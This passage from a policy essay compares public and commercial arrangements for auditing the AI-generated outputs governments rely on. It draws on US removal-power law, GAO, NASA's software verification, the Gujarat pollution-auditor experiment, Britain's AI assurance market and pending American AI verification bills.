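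A new statutory office could have exactly the powers and protections the layer needs. But it would need a law, a budget and staff, and agencies would keep using unchecked outputs while it recruited. A government could shorten the wait by starting with a small office that sets criteria and commissions audits, and leaving the daily checks to existing bodies.

Private firms can supply reviewers faster than any of these. The state should choose and pay these firms, because a firm that depends on the audited company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Under FedRAMP, the American programme for authorising cloud services, cloud companies usually choose and pay an accredited assessor themselves, but FedRAMP bars an assessor from judging a system it helped to prepare. A government would need a similar rule for consultants, since the firm it appoints to check a ministry's AI may have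 sold the ministry that AI or written some of the reports.

### Caputo's combination

Caputo would combine three kinds of auditor. Units inside each agency would compile a dossier on every AI system and decide whether it met the requirements. External government auditors (GAO and the inspectors general) would check whether the internal work was adequate. CAISI or a similar body would advise on what a dossier should contain. A central office would examine the systems that affect the most people or the most serious decisions.

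The central office would resemble the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews important regulations for the White House. Caputo suggests giving the job to that office or to a new unit in OMB, the White House budget office, but is unsure where it should go.

This covers all three jobs reasonably well, and Caputo recognises the internal units' main weakness, that they may share the blind spots of the teams they review. The central office is a more doubtful choice. OMB's current policy directs agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI", so the same organisation would be promoting AI and deciding when to slow it down. According to FedScoop, VA's efforts to remove barriers to innovation, in line with an OMB memo, may have introduced more vulnerabilities. A central office in OMB could choose which systems need extra scrutiny, but it would be poorly placed to judge whether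 that scrutiny worked.

If this combination were adapted from whole systems to individual outputs, the internal units would run the daily checks and the external auditors would recheck a sample.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

Most of these American candidates belong to the executive branch. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 makes it much harder to protect their leaders from removal by the president.

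President Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court ruled six to three that this restriction was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. It found that the FTC exercised executive power by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings and suing in court. The dissent objected that the ruling upset more than a century of practice and left basic questions unanswered, including what happens to civil servants who exercise some executive power.

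The decision leaves room for an auditor that only investigates and reports. The Supreme Court wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. It also cited an earlier case that had treated investigating and informing, unlike suing, as possible aids to Congress. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn likewise reads the opinion as leaving open the status of legislative-branch agencies.

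For an audit layer, much therefore depends on what the operator can do with its verdict:

| Power | Could Congress protect the official who holds it? |
|---|---|
| Read logs, recheck outputs and report to Congress | Probably, in a legislative agency |
| Publish error rates | Probably, for the same reason |
| Hold a department's output or delay its software update | Doubtful, because this interferes with how the department carries out the law |
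| Fine a supplier or make binding rules for it | Almost certainly not |

The answers in this table are inferences, since the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. Congress also can't solve the problem by giving GAO the power to hold outputs. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court ruled that GAO's head could not order budget cuts, because Congress cannot assign the job of carrying out the law to an official it can remove.

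Congress could still protect the audit office through procedural rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the Court has never questioned general rules on the procedures agencies must follow. Congress could require every agency that relies on AI to keep full logs, submit a random sample for checking and publish the results. The president could still replace the head of the audit office, but the new head would have to follow the same procedures. For an office run by a board, Congress could also require the consent of at least one minority-party member. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act, a serious drawback for an operator that has to clear a briefing by the end of the day.

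### Auditors who answer to a legislature

GAO belongs to the legislative branch, and its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. A commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three candidates, according to GAO, and the president normally nominates one of them for the Senate to confirm. The long term is meant to outlast any president, but it also makes each appointment matter more.

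Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, reports that on 16 November President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, to head GAO. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said that Republicans had skipped the commission's bipartisan deliberations. A Senate committee has since advanced the nomination. Heckman (2026), in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*, writes that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, is preventing the Senate from approving Ueland in a single vote with other nominees.

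The nomination would create its own self-review problem. GAO measured agencies' AI purchases against guidance from OMB, which Ueland helped run, so Ueland could end up auditing the results of that office's policies. More than a dozen groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Public Citizen, had already urged Congress to remove the president from the selection process, according to Roll Call's *Interest groups say president should not pick next GAO chief* (2026).

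Legal access can also be weaker in practice than on paper. CREW, an advocacy group critical of the administration, reports in *The changing of GAO's guard* that OMB's general counsel promised to cooperate with GAO only if its investigations did not "unduly impede" the president's agenda. GAO's funding is also vulnerable. In 2025 a House committee approved a bill to cut it by about half, although the final law kept it at its previous level.

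In Britain, the head of the National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons. The prime minister proposes a candidate, but needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who by convention comes from the opposition. The appointment lasts ten years and cannot be renewed. Removal requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. A commission of MPs, rather than the Treasury, examines the office's budget.

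These rules give the executive fewer openings than the American ones. But the auditor can only report and recommend, and a government with a large majority can usually win any vote on what to do about the findings. The British arrangement suits auditing the layer, where publicity is the main sanction. It suits the daily checks less well, because a parliamentary officer who blocked a minister's briefing would be helping to run the department.

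### NASA's software verifiers

NASA has run a public verification programme for more than 30 years. Its staff check whether software that other teams write for spacecraft will do what it should, avoid doing what it shouldn't and cope when something goes wrong. Engineers call this independent verification and validation. Verification tests whether the software meets its specification, and validation tests whether the specification describes what the mission needs.

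The idea gained support after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. NASA hired a contractor to check the shuttle's flight software independently, but by the early 1990s it planned to stop paying for the work. A National Research Council committee objected and concluded that NASA's process for developing shuttle software was inadequate without the independent checks. Nancy Leveson, who had run the earlier experiment with 27 student programs, chaired the committee. In 1993 NASA opened a permanent verification centre in Fairmont, West Virginia.

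NASA's software verification programme aims for three kinds of independence. The verifiers choose their own methods and tools, so they are less likely to repeat the developers' mistakes. They report through NASA's safety organisation rather than the project's managers, so they can take an unresolved problem to someone who is not responsible for the launch date. Their main budget is separate from the projects' budgets. In the early years, projects paid for much of the verification themselves, so managers who were short of money had a reason to buy less of it.

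If departments paid for each check, one near its spending limit would soon start rating its briefings as low-risk. A central budget would remove that incentive, but a department that pays nothing may send everything for review. The operator of the audit layer could limit demand as NASA does. NASA requires independent verification mainly for its most important missions, and concentrates on the parts of their software where a fault would do the most harm.

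The programme has cost roughly $40 million a year, a small fraction of 1% of NASA's budget. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of an audit layer, since NASA checks a few dozen projects over several years while a large department may produce thousands of outputs a day. NASA's selective approach is a more useful guide to managing cost, since it does not verify everything independently even though its software errors can kill people.

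Verification also helps only with what the verifiers examine. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software supplied thruster data in imperial units to a navigation team that expected metric units. The investigation board listed inadequate verification of that software among the contributing causes. An audit layer could similarly miss errors from a consultant's chatbot or a spreadsheet that nobody logs.

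NASA's arrangements for budgets and reporting transfer better to an audit layer than its methods for checking software. A spacecraft's software has a detailed specification and changes slowly, and its engineers have years to fix what the verifiers find. The heating briefing had no specification beyond the official's question, and its reviewers had until the end of the day.

### Small states

Sampling burdens a small country more, because it usually needs about as many checks as a big one. The 1,825 checks in the earlier example would take one reviewer 37 working days, so a government with only one suitable reviewer would lose that person for almost two months.

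Even if countries merge their samples, each still needs enough checks of its own to spot a serious problem. If five countries of equal size share a sample and find an error rate of 5%, four of them might have a rate of 3% and the fifth 13%. But countries can share the cost of testing the checking software, employing a few specialists and investigating suppliers.

Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu have pooled financial audits under a Pacific regional programme. Their auditors worked in joint teams on each country's accounts, which gave small offices access to more staff and experience. A similar programme for AI audits could send the same two or three specialists to each country in turn. The national auditor would still sign the report, so no government would have to accept a foreign body's ruling on its own briefings.

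Mutual recognition would save small states work without requiring a shared staff. More than 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria arrangement, under which a security certificate issued by one member's scheme for an IT product can count in the others. Members generally limit recognition to the less demanding levels of testing, and some keep their own checks for the most sensitive uses. Small states could likewise accept each other's tests of a model or a checker. Accepting each other's verdicts on outputs would be harder, because the correct answer about a heating grant, for example, depends on national law. A checker's error rates may also change with the language, so a country would have to retest some claims in its own language.

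Shared tools are the easiest form of cooperation. Estonia and Finland jointly maintain X-Road, software that lets government databases exchange information, but each country runs its own copy and keeps its own data. Audit offices in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain have published a common guide to auditing machine learning. Singapore's KnowOrNot and the British institute's testing framework, Inspect, are open source, so a small state can use them without asking permission.

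If ten countries share the same checker, a type of error it misses will get through in all ten. The partner that maintains the software may also gain influence over the criteria. Members could reduce both risks if each country tested the checker on its own documents and kept the right to use a different one.

### Three workable divisions of labour

In one arrangement, each agency's audit unit would do the daily checks of that agency's outputs, the national auditor would recheck a random sample, and a technical institute would set the criteria after public consultation. A government could start quickly because these bodies may already exist, and sensitive text would stay where it is. However, the reviewers would work for the people whose briefings they delay, and Wisconsin's food benefit reviews show the risk of that. The national auditor would also need to report every few months, far more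 often than most do now.

A central digital agency could instead run the checks for every department, with the national auditor testing its work and an independent board setting the criteria. Every department would be held to the same standard, and small ones would not need their own specialists. In the United States, the board would probably have to either only give advice or work for Congress for its members to be protected from the president. This arrangement depends heavily on one checker and one team, so a single mistake could affect the whole government. The digital agency may also have built the assistant it is checking, in which case another body should run those checks.

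A government could also create a statutory office to check only the outputs that can deprive people of money or rights, such as benefit refusals and immigration decisions. Agencies would check the rest. The office would need fewer reviewers than a service for the whole government, and its staff could learn the relevant law well. The national auditor would recheck its verdicts, and the legislature would set the main criteria, including the highest acceptable error rate. But agencies would have an incentive to describe their outputs as low-stakes, so the office would need the power to inspect outputs described that way too. It would probably not check the heating briefing, which doesn't decide anyone's claim, even though the minister's decision could affect every household that receives the grant.

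## Public or commercial assurance: the arguments

These arrangements all put public bodies in charge, but a government could buy much of the work from private firms. Under public operation, civil servants run the checks, while under commercial assurance, firms sell them to either the agency that uses an output or the supplier that produced it. The government also has to settle who chooses the reviewers, who pays them and who decides what counts as an error. It can keep control of all three decisions even when a private firm runs the checks.

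### Auditors who depend on their clients

The main argument for public operation is that auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt.

Defenders of commercial auditing reply that an audit firm depends on its reputation, so a false report will cost it more than it earns. That is true if clients want accuracy, but a client who only needs a certificate may prefer an auditor known for leniency.

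*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors stop depending on their clients. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Most of the factories in the study made textiles. Each factory chose and paid a private firm, which was supposed to measure the factory's air and water pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. But a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), and factories paid 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

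For two years from 2009, the researchers and the regulator changed the system for a random half of 473 factories:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

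Near the end, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of factories under the old rules. The table below is based on the published regression results.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne dust were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range, and 59% above the limit.

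Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors.

The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator rarely imposing its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, unless pollution was far above the limit.

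### How far Gujarat transfers to AI

The auditors in Gujarat were private firms under both sets of rules, so the experiment did not test whether civil servants would have done better. It is good evidence that the audited party should not choose or pay its auditors, and it supports a mixed system at least as well as a fully public one.

The study also tested the changes together. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, and that the effect could fade if auditors began to collude with the people who recheck their work. They roughly estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300.

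AI outputs should be easier to recheck than a factory's emissions, because a logged briefing stays the same while emissions can change between visits. In the earlier staffing example, ten reviewers check 500 claims a day between them. Rechecking 20% of those claims would take only two more people (100 claims × 6 minutes ÷ 300 minutes per person).

Paying for accuracy would be harder to copy, because two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a source supports a claim, whereas two laboratories can measure pollution in the same way. A bonus for matching a second reviewer would partly reward guessing that person's opinion. It would be safer to base the bonus on finding planted errors and on checking claims with a definite answer, such as dates, sums and quotations.

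Better incentives also do little to prevent honest mistakes. Many of the Gujarat auditors could have measured the pollution properly but chose not to. A reviewer whose checking program fails to detect the same errors as the assistant will miss them however the fund pays. The factories also cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, but an agency that faces no consequences for a high error rate may come to accept it.

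### Secret data, withdrawn services and legislatures

Another argument for public operation is that some data cannot leave government. A checker may need intelligence reports, cabinet papers or tax records, and an ordinary commercial service would send them to a company's servers.

The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is that companies can work where the data is held. Contractors with security clearance already work inside defence ministries, and an Imperial College London study of British defence and security found that skills shortages in government were one reason for demand for outside assurance. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) points to a pilot of secure enclaves, which let an evaluator work on a system without exposing confidential material. Secrecy is therefore a strong reason for the government to control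 the place and the equipment, but a reason to employ the reviewers itself only where it would refuse to clear any outsider.

A private supplier can also withdraw its service. Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a conviction over Enron that the Supreme Court later overturned, and its clients had to find new auditors. In AI, suppliers retire models and testing tools at a few weeks' notice. An agency could be left with a new version of its assistant that nobody can check.

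Public services can also stop, as when a budget dispute closed much of the US federal government for 43 days in late 2025. Civil servants who use a commercial model to check outputs can lose access to it as suddenly as a private firm can. Under either system, a government can protect itself by keeping its own copies of the logs, test questions and checking software, and by having an open-weight model ready as a substitute.

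The last argument for public operation is accountability. A legislature can summon officials and cut their budget, and freedom of information law lets outsiders read their letters. The public learned through such scrutiny how little the department had known about Deloitte's use of AI in the welfare report.

Accountability to a legislature can still be weak. Britain's national auditor has reported excessive benefit errors for decades without being able to stop them, and *Trump v. Slaughter* limits how far Congress can protect an American operator from the president. A client or an injured third party may be able to sue a negligent private auditor, while governments often have legal immunities. But someone has to discover the negligence first, which is harder if a commercial contract keeps the audit report confidential. A government that buys assurance should therefore insist on the right to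 publish the results.

### When the government defines the right answer

An operator inside government may favour answers that suit the government. Governments' treatment of official statistics gives some reason to worry. From 2007 Argentina's government interfered with the national statistics institute, which then reported inflation far below independent estimates for years. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job figures, alleging without evidence that they were rigged.

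The Argentine case also shows the value of having more than one source of figures, since private economists helped to expose the false ones. But being private did not protect these economists from the government, which fined several of their firms.

The most relevant AI example is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, OMB, instructing federal agencies on how to carry out President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The memorandum sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas".

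Agencies had to put both principles into new contracts from 11 December 2025. They should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and no later than before a contract is extended. By 11 March 2026, agencies also had to give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

The memo has two levels of disclosure. Every supplier must provide:

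- its rules on acceptable use
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way to send feedback, which can be a general inbox

An agency that wants more information may ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It should avoid demanding model weights where it can. The memo doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administrative work. It also doesn't cover national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it there.

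Supporters see the directive as protection against hidden political bias. Vought described it as "increasing trust" in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Such bias is a real danger, because a supplier could slant the advice that thousands of officials receive by adding one line to a model's instructions. Seeing those instructions would help an auditor of outputs, and the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is close to what a calibration check measures.

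Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports this, as even the bias tests that agencies may ask to see were run by the supplier. According to the memo, when an agency buys a model through a reseller, the information available will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

A bigger problem for an audit layer is that the memo never defines "ideological dogma". The executive order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example, so the administration had a particular set of views in mind. Suppose a briefing states that the heating grant reaches fewer eligible immigrant households than others, and cites a sound evaluation. An auditor would find that the source supports the claim, but an official could still report it as ideological. Read strictly, the memo doesn't support that complaint,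 because its neutrality rule covers only judgements that developers deliberately build into a model and that the user neither asks for nor can readily see. But each agency applies the rule to its own suppliers, and a supplier that fears losing a contract may train its model to avoid the subject.

The memo could therefore be both too weak and too political, with a vague standard and little independent checking of whether anyone meets it. Digital Policy Alert lists the memo as in force. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

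Commercial assurance would not remove this risk. The memo works entirely through contracts with private companies, and a government that can write political criteria into a contract for a model can write them into a contract for an audit. Keeping the criteria narrow and public helps more. A minister has much less room to influence a verdict on whether page 12 of an evaluation contains a figure than to influence a score for neutrality.

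### Hiring, speed and one checker for everyone

Governments also struggle to hire AI specialists, who can earn far more at technology companies. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let the American AI institute (CAISI) pay critical technical experts above the normal federal pay scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre, a kind of body that works for government but can compete with industry for staff.

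Private audit firms have trouble hiring too. British firms, especially smaller ones, told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that they could not find or keep people with the right mix of skills. Checking outputs also depends less on AI specialists than safety testing does. A benefits officer is the person most likely to notice an outdated rule on heating grants, and governments already employ many benefits officers.

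Public bodies can be slow, as the 18-month audit of American AI purchases showed, but private certification can be slow too. The British roadmap cites a survey in which Common Criteria security certification of IT products took six months to a year on average. Speed seems to depend more on the kind of check than on who does it, since a check run by software takes seconds and an investigation takes months, whoever does it.

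The objection to a single central checker is more serious. Suppose ten departments rely on a new eligibility rule, and any checker has a 10% chance of misreading it. If all ten use the same checker, there is a 10% chance that every department gets the rule wrong. If each has its own and the mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one department gets it wrong, but almost no chance that all of them do. The expected number of departments in error is one in both cases, but separate checkers will usually disagree, which gives someone a reason to look at the rule again.

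A private market offers this protection only if the firms really differ. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so ten audit firms that use the leading models may amount to only two or three independent checkers. Several firms could even license the same checking software. A public operator can run two different checkers itself and send their disagreements to a person. A central service can also fix an error for every department with one correction.

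### Britain's market for AI assurance

Britain has gone furthest in trying to build up commercial assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's September 2025 roadmap counts 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. The market added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the government hopes that figure will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of these totals, which also include companies that do other AI assurance work.

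The roadmap acknowledges that customers cannot easily judge the quality of what these firms sell, and that no existing AI assurance certificate comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. It cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. According to the roadmap, auditors also have trouble getting information, because companies worry about trade secrets, put commercial work first or never kept the records.

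The department considered three ways to raise quality:

| Option | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individual professionals | Shows customers that staff have the right skills | Training and qualifications hardly exist yet |
| Certify the methods that firms use | Makes services more consistent | Slow and costly, and could lock in methods that experts still dispute |
| Accredit whole firms | Gives customers a recognised mark of quality | Few standards exist to judge firms against |

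It chose to start with individual professionals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. That order is sensible, but a ministry buying assurance today has no official mark to rely on. Certifying people also does not address the incentive problem. Gujarat's auditors needed degrees and regular recertification, but many still filed false reports.

The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, to open in spring 2026. In June it backed the launch of an AI Assurance Consortium under BCS, the professional body for computing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need from clients. These are meant to lead to professional certification. techUK, a trade association, runs the consortium's industry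 advisory group for companies that build, buy and use AI. Their knowledge will be useful, but some of these companies will help decide how much of their own systems auditors may see.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports similar trouble among businesses using AI, which want independent assurance but have no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though the British government reached much the same one. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, found in *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* that assurance providers wanted regulators to help create demand, since many firms don't realise they need outside checks. A commercial market may therefore need considerable government involvement before it works.

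### Keeping private auditors but not letting clients choose them

Some proposals keep private auditors but, as in Gujarat, don't let the audited company choose its own. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists suggested a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign auditors as a neutral intermediary.

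The proposal is partly a response to *Trump v. Slaughter*. Its premise is that the decision will erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies, so Congress should have federal agencies oversee private auditors instead. This would put some distance between the president and each audit, but a president who could replace the clearinghouse's leaders could still influence which firms it accredits and which audits they get. Random assignment from a published list would make favouritism easier to spot.

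The fee is also a weak point as long as it is voluntary. Companies that expect a good report are the most likely to opt in, and a company that gets a bad one could leave, whereas Gujarat's factories could not opt out of the new rules.

A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have an independent non-profit run the common fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. Putting a non-profit in charge helps with the competition-law problems that can arise when rival companies pool money. The non-profit would also be more independent of the president than a federal body, but it would have less power to make a company hand over records.

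### Licensed verifiers in Congress

Two American bills would rely on private "independent verification organizations" licensed by the government. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. CAISI would license the verifiers, and AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. The verifier would check whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. It would override, for three years, state laws aimed at the development of AI models.

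Obernolte followed this with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose text dates from 22 July. It puts a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing. Its verification rules apply to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Verifiers would report at least every six months, and the government and the company would receive each report at the same time, so the company could not ask for a softer version first. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

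A wider group of developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A developer could pay its auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

Supporters like the combination of public standards and private expertise. A piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for verification and attract engineers to it. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* stresses that CAISI, not companies, would decide how much risk is acceptable, with advice from security agencies and outside experts. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* praises the June draft for letting a verifier alert federal and state attorneys general, who could then go to court.

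Both bills let the developer choose its verifier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a conflict of interest, and the evidence from Gujarat supports the criticism. A ban on payment by results does not stop a company from hiring a more lenient firm next time. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, but Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, and it had little chance of catching them without regular rechecks.

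The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money. This could work for disasters that lead to large claims. It suits government outputs less well, because a pensioner who never learns that an assistant misstated the rules will not file a claim, and the insurer will lose nothing. The June draft would also weaken financial pressure on the verifiers by making them immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited.

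Neither bill has become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again in the next one.

### The White House deadline

Some developers will hire outside auditors before any law requires it. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed on dates to implement it. By 31 December, each company has to set up its own internal team and appoint an outside auditor for "model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce how they will introduce internal controls, including ones to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

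Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The deadline will at least bring outsiders into companies that have mostly evaluated themselves. But each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. A company would meet the deadline by signing a contract by 31 December, even if its auditor never published anything.

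### Safety audits do not check government outputs

These American schemes all examine how AI companies manage the risks of their models, but none checks whether an output a government relies on is true.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor examines | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The safety of companies' AI systems | Proposal |
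| Great American AI Act | The company, from licensed firms | The company's safety framework | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, from licensed firms | The company's handling of catastrophic risk | Bill, not law |
| White House accord | The company | "Model safety" | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |

The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve something like a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. Wrongly refusing heating grants to thousands of pensioners would not qualify. The definition also leaves out risks from lawful federal government activity, an exclusion that would cover most official use of an AI assistant.

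A safety auditor would rarely see the relevant evidence, because the department that uses a briefing holds the logs and files behind it.

A government could still borrow the better parts of these schemes to check model outputs, by accrediting several audit firms, paying them from a central fund, assigning them to departments at random and having a public body recheck some of their work. But the firms with enough security-cleared staff often sell consulting and software to the same departments, so excluding those with a conflict of interest might leave a small country with no firms to assign.
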